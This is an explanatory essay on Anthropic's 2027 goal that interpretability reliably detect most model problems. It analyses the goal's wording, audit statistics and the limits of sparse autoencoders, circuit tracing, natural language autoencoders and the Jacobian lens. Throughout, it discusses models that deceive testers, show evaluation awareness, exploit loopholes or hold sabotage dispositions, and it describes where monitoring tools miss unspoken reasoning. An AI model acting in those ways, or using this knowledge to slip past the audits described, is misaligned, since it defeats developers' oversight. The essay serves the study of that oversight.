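# Dario Amodei's 2027 interpretability goal and Anthropic's "race to the top"

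## What Amodei said about 2027, and what would count as success

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude language models. Dario Amodei and several colleagues founded it after leaving OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, at the end of 2020. They made it a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Amodei gave their reasons in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations. The founders expected AI systems to keep improving as developers used more computation and data, and they did not think OpenAI's leadership was taking the consequences seriously. Anthropic is now one of the leading developers. It went public on 19 November 2026, shortly after releasing Claude Fable 5.2, a model that the commentator Zvi recommends in *AI #195* for the hardest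 and most complex tasks.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was a senior research scientist at Google Brain and then vice president of research at OpenAI, where he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3. He puts the chance that AI goes very badly at about one in four. He still builds it, arguing that a responsible company at the front of the field pushes its rivals to raise their standards. He calls this a "race to the top", and one of his examples is interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computation. He told CFR that Anthropic had funded an interpretability team from the start, through about four years when the work had no commercial value, and had published the results for competitors to use.

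In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei argued that interpretability research had to mature before AI systems became overwhelmingly powerful. He thought many of the risks of AI exist because nobody understands how the systems work. Developers therefore cannot rule out unintended harmful behaviour, list the dangerous knowledge a model holds, or block every "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) in advance. He asked for more research, including from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and for light rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. He also wanted export controls on chips to China, which might give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use to work on interpretability. The 2027 goal appears in one sentence of the essay, in the passage on research.

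### Why a trained model is opaque

A programmer can point to the code that lets a customer tip a driver in a food-delivery app, but nobody can point to what makes a language model choose a particular word. Developers choose the architecture, data and training procedure. Training then adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the outputs are good. Amodei compares this to growing a plant, where the grower picks the species, water, light and trellis but not the plant's exact shape.

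A trained model processes text through many layers of multiplication and addition. Each layer produces a long list of intermediate numbers, called activations. Anyone who runs the model can record the activations, but it is hard to know what they mean.

The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* uses a toy model with three neurons. Researchers give it many texts about cats, average the activations and get the list 0.8, 0, 0.35. If each neuron is an axis, this list is a direction in three-dimensional space. A feature is a direction or pattern that corresponds to a concept people can name. Real models have thousands of axes, and their features can be surprisingly specific. Amodei mentions one for "genres of music that express discontent".

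Researchers had hoped to find one neuron for each concept. In image models they found some neurons of that kind, such as a car detector that responded to wheel detectors firing below the car. In language models, a few neurons made sense, but most responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. Anthropic's researchers explained this by superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept to a combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap. In Astral Codex Ten's illustration, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Three neurons make only three pairs, so this gains nothing, but 10,000 neurons make about 50 million pairs. Because each neuron is involved in many concepts, an observer learns very little from any single one.

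Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features, let researchers separate many of these combinations. Anthropic used them to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so Anthropic had found perhaps 3% of them, and possibly much less. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down and see how the model's behavior changes. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

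A circuit is a set of features that interact to produce a step of the computation. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The word "Dallas" activates a "Dallas" feature, which activates a "Texas" feature through a "located within" circuit. "Texas" and "capital" together then activate "Austin". A model could in principle reach the same answer by recalling a memorised pairing of question and answer. Tracing circuits could help distinguish such processes, which matters for safety because a harmless and a harmful process can also produce the same output. By April 2025 researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

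Research at this level of detail is called mechanistic interpretability. Elhage and colleagues described it in 2021 as an attempt to reverse engineer a model's computations, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*).

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, disputed part of this picture in October 2026, arguing that the field had misread its evidence for superposition. In preliminary audits of one open model, Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of the units he examined had one main function. Zvi's *I Can See Everything* collects the reactions. Some OpenAI staff were euphoric, several interpretability researchers were unimpressed, and Zvi himself took a position in between. testingthewaters adds that outsiders cannot tell whether the result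 carries over to the leading companies' models, because their architectures are secret. If Cammarata is right, the parts of a model are easier to name than Amodei assumed in 2025, but researchers would still have work to do to get from a list of parts to a test for faults.

### Three dates that press reports merged

In his essay, Amodei said Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He bet that, on the field's current trajectory, interpretability would become a true "MRI for AI", a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced systems, within 5 to 10 years. That would be between spring 2030 and spring 2035. He also warned that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. The phrase comes from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and means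 a large population of AI workers, each as able as a Nobel Prize winner across many fields and capable of any job a person can do on a computer.

Journalists tended to confuse the 2027 goal with the brain scan. *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025), which dates the essay to 24 April, reported the goal correctly in the body and gave five to ten years for the brain scans, but its headline changed detecting most problems into decoding AI. The headline of ITdaily's *Brain Scan for AI* gave 2027 as the date for the scan. The Sequence did the same in *The Need for AI Interpretability*, which described the goal as tools that reliably reveal what goes on inside a model when it makes a decision, and compared this to building an MRI.

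They had some excuse, because Amodei describes the long-run aim as a checkup with "a high probability of identifying a wide range of issues", and it is not obvious how that differs from reliably detecting most model problems. He seems to intend the checkup to do more than the 2027 goal, which covers only detection. The checkup would also cover a model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses, work on systems much more capable than those of 2025, and guide treatment, as a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again. But he never explains how the two goals are related, and if "reliably" and "most" are taken literally, the company's 2027 goal includes much of the ten-year one.

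Amodei's warning and his bet together imply that the country of geniuses could arrive years before the MRI. The gap would be more than two years if the systems appear at the end of 2027 and the MRI in spring 2030, the early end of his range, and about nine years if the dates are 2026 and 2035. The comparison needs some care, because "as soon as" marks the earliest plausible date, not his central estimate. But his other statements from the period do little to close the gap. He told CFR he was 70 or 80 percent confident that such systems would come in two, three or maybe four years, and four years from then was 2029, still before the earliest date in his range for the MRI.

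Amodei acknowledged the problem, writing that AI was moving so fast that "we might not have even this much time", and that he considered it basically unacceptable for humanity to be ignorant of how such systems work. He argued that interpretability is not all-or-nothing, and that each advance makes a good outcome somewhat more likely. On that view, the 2027 goal matters a great deal because it describes what the tools should be able to do at about the time when, by his forecast, people would first need them.

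The Federation of American Scientists memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* also notes this mismatch and bases its case for federal research money on it. It compares the estimate of 5 to 10 years with forecasts of human-level AI as early as 2027. The memo attributes the estimate to "AI companies", but its only source is Amodei's essay, so the figure is one well-informed person's bet.

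His forecast for AI has moved little since. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, "although it could also be considerably further out". Axios, in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), left out that qualification and presented the one or two years as his strong belief. Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from early 2026, describes his view as "just a few years away". Similarly, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), a public list of safety goals with target dates, calls it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" the company's systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. In November, ABC News, in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), carried a report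 that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. The country of geniuses had not arrived by then. Zvi wrote the same month that superintelligent AI researchers might appear within a year if trends continued, but also that they might not.

### The wording of the goal

Amodei called 2027 a goal. He did not forecast that Anthropic would meet it, and he did not make any model's release depend on it. The sentence in which he stated the goal is short, and almost every word in it is open to interpretation.

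Amodei does not specify in the essay whether "by 2027" means before the year begins or during it. The first is the ordinary meaning and puts the deadline at 31 December 2026. Companies often use the phrase more loosely to mean the second, which would give Anthropic until 31 December 2027. As of 5 December 2026, the first reading leaves under four weeks and the second almost thirteen months.

"Model problems" is harder to define. The essay's list for the brain scan includes tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking and flaws that jailbreaks exploit. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei worries about dangerous knowledge and occasional mistakes in high-stakes settings. These problems differ greatly in how hard they are to detect. A tendency to deceive may appear in one conversation out of a million, and the model might hide it from a tester, which is why Amodei compares behavioural testing for deceit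 to asking a suspect whether he is a terrorist. Ordinary factual errors are common and can be found without looking at activations. If "problems" covers everything, easy cases can dominate the score.

That affects how to interpret "most", which naturally means more than half. An auditor could count kinds of fault, count individual faults, or weight each fault by the harm it might do. Suppose a model has ten faults, nine trivial and one a disposition to sabotage its developer's research. An audit that finds only the nine trivial ones has detected 90% of the problems by count, but it has failed at the task that made people want an audit. More fundamentally, nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real model, so nobody can work out what share an audit has found. Researchers get around this by planting faults on purpose, which gives them a known total, but planted faults may not resemble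 those that arise by themselves.

Detecting a fault requires less than explaining it. An internal signal that a model is concealing something could be useful long before anyone could trace the circuit responsible. But detection has to come in time, because Amodei was writing about tests that developers would run before release and between rounds of training. Researchers who look inside a model to find out why it misbehaved in public are doing valuable work, but they are explaining a problem that the incident had already revealed.

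"Reliably" implies that the result can be repeated on the next model, by a different team, and on types of fault that the auditors have not practised on. It also rules out a tool that flags everything. The goal is stated for "interpretability", which leaves open whether the internal tools must succeed by themselves. This question matters for the experiment that Amodei offers as evidence of progress. One team at Anthropic gave a model a fault, for instance a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, and "some of them productively applied interpretability tools". A team that also used black-box methods, which examine the model's outputs and written reasoning, might have found the fault anyway, so white-box methods, which inspect the internals, can be credited only if we know what they added.

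### What Anthropic has published since

Amodei put no number on any of this in 2025, and the field had few metrics for interpretability. FAS suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology might start developing standard ones, but acknowledged that this could be premature.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap was the obvious place for a number. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to its models' capabilities, has required such a roadmap since the policy was rewritten in early 2026. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists the roadmap's four areas as security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The first version, dated 19 February 2026, included a goal that named interpretability. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of goals the company has since completed or changed, gives its target date as 1 October 2026. The goal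 concerned the "alignment assessments" Anthropic runs to see whether its models behave as intended. Anthropic said it would use interpretability in these assessments in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", and it expected to test the assessments on deliberately misaligned models. It had moderate confidence in the interpretability part of the goal and high confidence in the other parts. It warned that applying interpretability techniques to a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before release.

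This sentence is more careful than the one in Amodei's essay, but also much weaker. A single clue that behavioural tests had missed could count as "meaningful signal". The goal didn't specify what share of faults to catch or set a limit on false alarms.

On 19 October 2026 Anthropic retired the goal. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessment methods and that evidence from it featured in all recent system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. Anthropic had also tested its alignment arguments on deliberately faulty models, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It said it was dropping the goal because it wanted to reflect on which goals are most effective for alignment. The goals Anthropic listed on the same day cover security, the automated investigation of attacks, the monitoring of its own AI development, and two policy proposals.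 None includes a target for interpretability, and the alignment section contains only an explanation of the retirement and a promise to keep the public constitution, the document on how Claude should behave, up to date.

Anthropic can write testable goals, and the same archive contains one for an automated system that finds jailbreaks. It fixed the comparison in advance, requiring the system to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that the system had beaten the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. Readers may dispute the choice of test, but they can see how the system did on it. Interpretability is harder to test this way, as the trouble with "most" suggests, though planted faults could make a similar test possible.

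Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability researchers had historically aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, by breaking models into components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, he wrote, they had moved towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One of his reasons is that black-box methods may be becoming less effective, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

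This may be a step toward the 2027 goal, though it could be read as a retreat from the 2025 essay, which treated features and circuits as the way to build the MRI. The goal to "reliably detect most model problems" does not require a complete account of the mechanisms, and a team that wants to catch faults soon would sensibly stop waiting for one. Tracing causes matters less for this goal because it usually starts from a fault that somebody has already noticed.

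### A yardstick: detection rate and false alarm rate

Doctors judge a screening test by its detection rate and its false alarm rate, and the same measures work for an audit of AI models. For an audit, the detection rate is the share of faulty models that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound models that it flags. Both are needed because an audit that flags every model has a perfect detection rate but doesn't help the developer tell faulty models from sound ones.

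A developer wants to know how likely it is that a model has a serious fault, given the audit's result. That depends on the audit's detection rate and false alarm rate, and on how common serious faults were before the audit. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a serious fault, and the audit has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. These inputs are illustrative; nobody has measured them for frontier models. The audit flags 90 of the faulty models and misses 10. It also flags 45 of the 900 sound models and clears 855. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of a serious fault from 10% to about 1.2% (10 of 865 cleared models), and a flag raises it from 10% to about 67% (90 of 135 flagged models).

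In general, if p is the share of models with a fault, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

chance of a fault after a clean result = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

chance of a fault after a flag = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

The table varies one input at a time from the example in its first row.

| Faulty models | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Chance of a fault after a clean result | Chance of a fault after a flag |
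|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 10% | 60% | 5% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 10% | 90% | 20% | 1.4% | 33% |
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 0.1% | 15% |
| 50% | 90% | 5% | 9.5% | 95% |

A detection rate of 60% would literally count as "most", and it leaves a cleared model with a 4.5% chance of a serious fault, a little under half the chance before the audit. That reduction is useful, but few people would take it as assurance that a "country of geniuses" has no serious fault. A higher false-alarm rate barely changes the chance that a cleared model has a serious fault, but it makes a flag much less informative. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, two flags in three are mistaken, and a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to dismiss the next one. The last two rows show that the results also depend heavily on how common serious faults are before the audit. If half of all models had a serious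 fault, a model cleared by even the good audit in the first row would still have an almost one in ten chance of having one.

Amodei's sentence doesn't imply a specific threshold. A detection rate of 90% with 5% false alarms, repeated by different teams on different models and on the kinds of fault that matter most, would convince nearly anyone that the goal had been met, while a rate of 55% from one team on one model would convince hardly anyone. For a wide range of results in between, Anthropic could claim success and a critic could deny it, and both positions would be consistent with Amodei's wording.

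Small samples widen the range further. If auditors find 9 out of 10 planted faults, the observed detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. Researchers would have to audit 59 sound models without a single false alarm to say with the same confidence that the false alarm rate is below 5%, so experiments with a handful of models cannot settle how reliable an audit is.

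Tests of interpretability should also count how many more faulty models auditors catch with it than with black-box methods alone. Suppose auditors who see only outputs and written reasoning catch 85 of 100 faulty models, and auditors who also have white-box tools catch 90, with no more false alarms. Interpretability has then added 5 detections, a third of the faulty models the first group missed. If those 5 include the deceptive models, they may be worth more than the other 85. An experiment can show this only if both groups audit the same models.

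## Method papers: how much of a model the tools can read

An audit based on interpretability can only be as good as the readings it starts from. Researchers who introduce a new method usually test its readings by measuring how much of an activation the method accounts for, and by altering what they think it has found to see whether the model's output changes as predicted.

Four of Anthropic's methods matter most for the 2027 goal. Amodei's essay relied on two of them, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing. The other two, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, date from May and July 2026 and turn activations into words. Each method misses part of what goes on in a model, though not all of them miss the same part.

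### Sparse autoencoders and what they leave out

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) copies an activation through a bottleneck. Its encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, … fₙ, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder gives each feature a fixed direction d and adds up the active ones:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant and x̂ is the copy. In the simplest version, where all the directions have the same length, training minimises the average over many activations of

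‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalises a bad copy, the second penalises heavy use of features, and the number λ sets the trade-off. If λ is zero, the network can copy almost perfectly using features no one can interpret. A very large λ makes it use few features and copy badly. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. They name the features afterwards by reading the texts on which each one is strongest.

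Amodei's figure of over 30 million features comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), who trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet for *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The largest had about 34 million features, but roughly 65% of them were never active in the sample of text the researchers checked, which leaves about 12 million working features. If the model holds a billion concepts, as Amodei guessed, those features would cover a little over 1% of them, compared with about 3% for the full 34 million. Neither percentage is reliable, because nobody knows how many concepts a model has, and a larger SAE often splits one feature into several finer ones.

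Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest sparse autoencoder. An auditor who searched the features for one of the missing boroughs would have wrongly concluded that the model had not learned about it.

The copy is also imperfect. Researchers usually score it by explained variance, which is calculated by dividing the average squared error by the average squared distance of activations from their mean, then subtracting the result from 1. A perfect copy scores 1, and always guessing the mean activation scores 0. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs scored at least 0.65, so they missed up to 35% of the variance. Some of what an SAE misses affects the model's predictions. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI replaced real activations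 in GPT-4 with copies from an SAE of 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computation.

In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs were good enough for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that did not appear in the training data. They compared SAEs with linear probes, which are among the simplest detectors. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high enough.

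The linear probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector using only the best SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. One using about 20 features fitted them well but did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Using an SAE trained on chat data closed about half that gap.

I wouldn't dismiss the result, even though the comparison arguably favoured the probe, since someone had already thought of harmful intent and collected examples of it. The experiment did not test the main attraction of SAEs, which was that they might turn up concepts nobody had thought to look for.

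If the SAE had isolated the model's own concept of harmful intent, a few features should have been enough to detect it. The DeepMind team later cut back its SAE research.

### Circuit tracing

Features describe what a model represents at one point, but not how it gets from one point to the next. Anthropic's circuit tracing papers of March 2025 tried to trace those steps. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues described the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

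The researchers started by building a replacement model. A language model alternates between attention, which moves information between words, and blocks of neurons that process the information at each word. They replaced those blocks with a relative of the SAE, trained to reproduce the blocks' output using sparse features. Without corrections, the replacement model predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time. So for each prompt they studied, they copied the attention patterns from the original model and added corrections for the remaining errors, which made the two models' outputs match exactly.

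Holding attention fixed let the researchers calculate each feature's direct effect on later features using only multiplication and addition. They drew these effects as an attribution graph. Its nodes are input words, active features, error corrections and possible outputs, and its links show how much each node contributes to another. They pruned the weak links, grouped similar features by hand and tested the resulting explanation on the original model. In the Dallas example from Amodei's essay, they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

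Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the paper's examples come from that quarter. The estimate depends on their own judgement of what counts as satisfying, and the prompts were short. The error corrections make the replacement's answer right without explaining anything, so a graph can lead back to a node that nobody can interpret. Because the method copies the attention patterns, it cannot explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

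Anthropic still uses both methods, mostly in supporting roles. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (May 2026) used attribution graphs to check a hypothesis suggested by a more convenient tool, and SAE features to check that tool's descriptions in general. They recommend using a quick method to propose an explanation and a more demanding one to test it.

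### Natural language autoencoders

The natural language autoencoder (NLA) was the more convenient tool. Like an SAE, it passes an activation through a bottleneck and reconstructs it, but the NLA's bottleneck is a passage of English. Anthropic describes the process as a round trip from activation to text and back.

Both halves of an NLA are modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe an activation, and the activation is inserted in the prompt where one word would normally go. It writes four or five short passages. The second, the reconstructor, stops at the layer the activation came from. It estimates the activation from the description, without access to the original activation or the text that produced it. Training minimises the average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where h is the activation, z the description and R(z) the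 reconstructor's estimate.

Without training, the copies do this badly. The verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with supervised training. They cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This brought explained variance to between 0.3 and 0.4.

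The rest of the training used reinforcement learning. The verbalizer wrote descriptions, the reconstructor tried to rebuild the activation from each one, and the verbalizer earned a higher reward when the error was smaller. At the same time, the reconstructor trained on the descriptions to reduce its error. A penalty discouraged the verbalizer from drifting away from readable text. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an explained variance between 0.6 and 0.8.

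That reward does not require a description to be true. Two networks that train together could develop a private code in which the word "rabbit" stands for something unrelated to rabbits. The verbalizer could also quote the input text, which would help the reconstructor but not show an auditor how the model interpreted the text. Because the verbalizer is a full language model, it could also infer something plausible that the activation does not contain. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this objection, arguing that explained variance compares one vector with another and does not establish whether the claims in the description are correct.

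Another worry is that the verbalizer picks up some of its habits of description in the supervised stage, when it first learns to imitate Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what a model might be processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

The researchers tested whether the descriptions relied on a private code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, then gave the altered versions to the reconstructor. These changes should have disrupted a code that depended on exact wording or order, but explained variance fell only slightly. This is good evidence that the ordinary meaning of the text carries most of the information, though it doesn't prove that the meaning is accurate.

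Their test for invented content gave a worse result. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract and check the claims the descriptions made about each text. Many claims were false, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved. This weakens the hope that better reconstruction scores will bring more truthful descriptions.

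The NLA's broad claims about a text's theme were right more often than its specific ones, and most of its false claims were at least related to the subject. Its output for a text about Korean historical records, for example, referred to a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to check individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to read for themes and look for repeated claims.

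This advice is based on claims that anyone can check against the input. Auditors are usually more interested in claims about the model's own processing, such as that it has recognised a test, which no text can confirm. The researchers tested these claims by making prompts more realistic or by directly weakening the model's internal representation of being tested. Both changes generally lowered the evaluation awareness in the NLA's readings. The readings therefore track something real, but the researchers warn that they are not calibrated, so a reading of 20% does not mean that the model estimates a 20% chance of a test.

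The researchers also tried to change the model's behaviour by editing a description. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description at the end of that line suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, then passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were garbled.

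A second edit is more persuasive because it did not mention the desired output. The model's instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model gave even numbers when users asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

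A later paper, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that an NLA trained on one model still works on lightly retrained versions of it, with little loss of explained variance. That would help a developer who wants to audit several versions between rounds of training. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a harder test of content, using the open model Qwen3-8B. One task is to identify a writer's native language from an essay in English. The model is also asked the question directly, in 32 wordings, to check whether it can simply state the answer. This control addresses a weakness in the original evaluations, which a language model could mostly have passed by reading the input.

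NLAs also take a lot of compute. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors therefore have to choose which parts to examine, and they will miss a fault that appears briefly in another part.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes much less compute to run and gives less detailed results. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) designed it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later.

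Imagine nudging one number in an activation halfway through the model. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and slightly changes the numbers in the last one. The Jacobian is the table of all these sensitivities, with an entry for each pair of numbers. For a single prompt, the table mixes the general effect of an activation with the peculiarities of that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged it over the positions in a text and over 1,000 texts, which gave one matrix J for each layer. The reading for an activation h is then

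lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

The matrix J carries the activation forward to the last layer, "norm" rescales it, and W is the model's table for converting a final state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, giving a ranked list of tokens. An older method, the logit lens, skips J and treats an intermediate state as if it were the final one, which works well only in later layers. Gurnee and colleagues compared the two methods on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step, and the J-lens found the step more reliably on every set.

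Their best-known test uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens shows it in the middle layers. Its presence there could be a by-product of the calculation, so the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" inside the model. Each token has its own direction in the activations. The researchers measured how strongly the activation pointed along the "spider" and "ant" directions, then exchanged the two values and left everything else unchanged. If the activation had strength 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", it would now have 1 and 5. After the swap, the model answered 6.

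The researchers found that swapping the animal took effect earlier in the network than swapping the number, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to get the number. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction contains a little of "8", so that the swap inserted the answer directly. On 50 questions of this kind, with a randomly chosen substitute, the swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

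The same substitution can also redirect several calculations. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. Across a wider set of 192 trials, Gurnee and colleagues' swaps succeeded 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

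Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the parts of an activation that the J-lens can read. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. To see how much it matters, they took 90 two-step questions and derived a direction for each unspoken step without using the J-lens. They split each direction into the part inside the J-space, typically 10 to 15% of its variance, and the part outside it, then swapped each part separately.

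| What the researchers swapped | Share of questions where the answer changed as expected |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside the J-space | 28% |
| The part outside, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

The J-space contains a small part of the variance but accounted for most of the effect, so explained variance can be a misleading measure of any method. An NLA with a score of 0.7 leaves out 30% of the variance, at least three times as much as the J-space contains. It could in principle lose everything the model uses for silent reasoning and still get a good score. The NLA's editing experiments suggest that this does not happen in practice, but the score alone would not reveal it.

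The J-lens also has outside support. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a contribution from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who independently replicated some of the findings on an open model. The Hugging Face article *J-Space* reproduces a small example. These replications matter because outsiders cannot run the original experiments on Claude's internals.

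### What the J-lens misses

Some of the gaps come from the J-lens's vocabulary, which has one direction for each token and therefore no entry for a concept that takes several. In a scenario about blackmail, it showed the fragments "black" and "ext", which a reader had to recognise as parts of "blackmail" and "extortion". It also doesn't show how the words in its list relate to one another, so an auditor could not tell from a list containing "user", "deceive" and "model" who was deceiving whom. Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions that read longer words and phrases, but one needs its vocabulary fixed in advance and the other requires training two more models.

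Other readings make no sense, especially in the first third of the network. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced part of this problem to the averaging. Some positions in a text produce very noisy sensitivities, and the original method gives them the same weight as the rest. Their J++ lens, published in October 2026, sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster and learns how much weight to give it, which mostly means discarding the bad ones. It also changes how the sensitivities are calculated and filters out irrelevant tokens. The result is still one matrix per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens, but they give no figures and call the work preliminary.

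Cleaner readings will not reveal computation that never passes through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 continue a passage with lines of roughly equal length. The model broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have been tracking their length. Yet the J-lens showed no numbers, and swapping the numbers in the J-space did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared in the readings, and the same swap changed the answer. The model had the information both times, but it appeared in the readings only when the model had to report it or reason with it.

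They found the same division when they removed the strongest J-space contents. The model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step dropped to almost zero. Its performance in mathematics fell much less when it wrote out its working. The J-lens is therefore most useful when the chain of thought leaves out the steps of a solution, since the model still has to hold them somewhere. Gurnee and colleagues warn that training could reinforce a misaligned behaviour until it runs automatically, as the line breaks do, and the J-lens offers less protection against this. They do not claim that monitoring the J-space would catch every sophisticated plan.

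### Why these scores are not detection rates

The swaps show that some readings identify information the model uses to produce its answer. For example, when a researcher replaces an unspoken "spider" with "ant", the model answers 6. A linear probe can't show this by itself, because it may pick up information that is in the activations but doesn't affect the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues got the 70% success rate on questions they chose, whose intermediate step they already knew and could name in a single token. An auditor looking for an unknown fault has neither advantage, so the figure shouldn't be treated as a 70% detection rate. Explained variance can't be used as a detection rate either, because faults need not be spread through the activations in proportion to variance. A model's disposition to sabotage research, for example, might occupy a tiny share of the activations.

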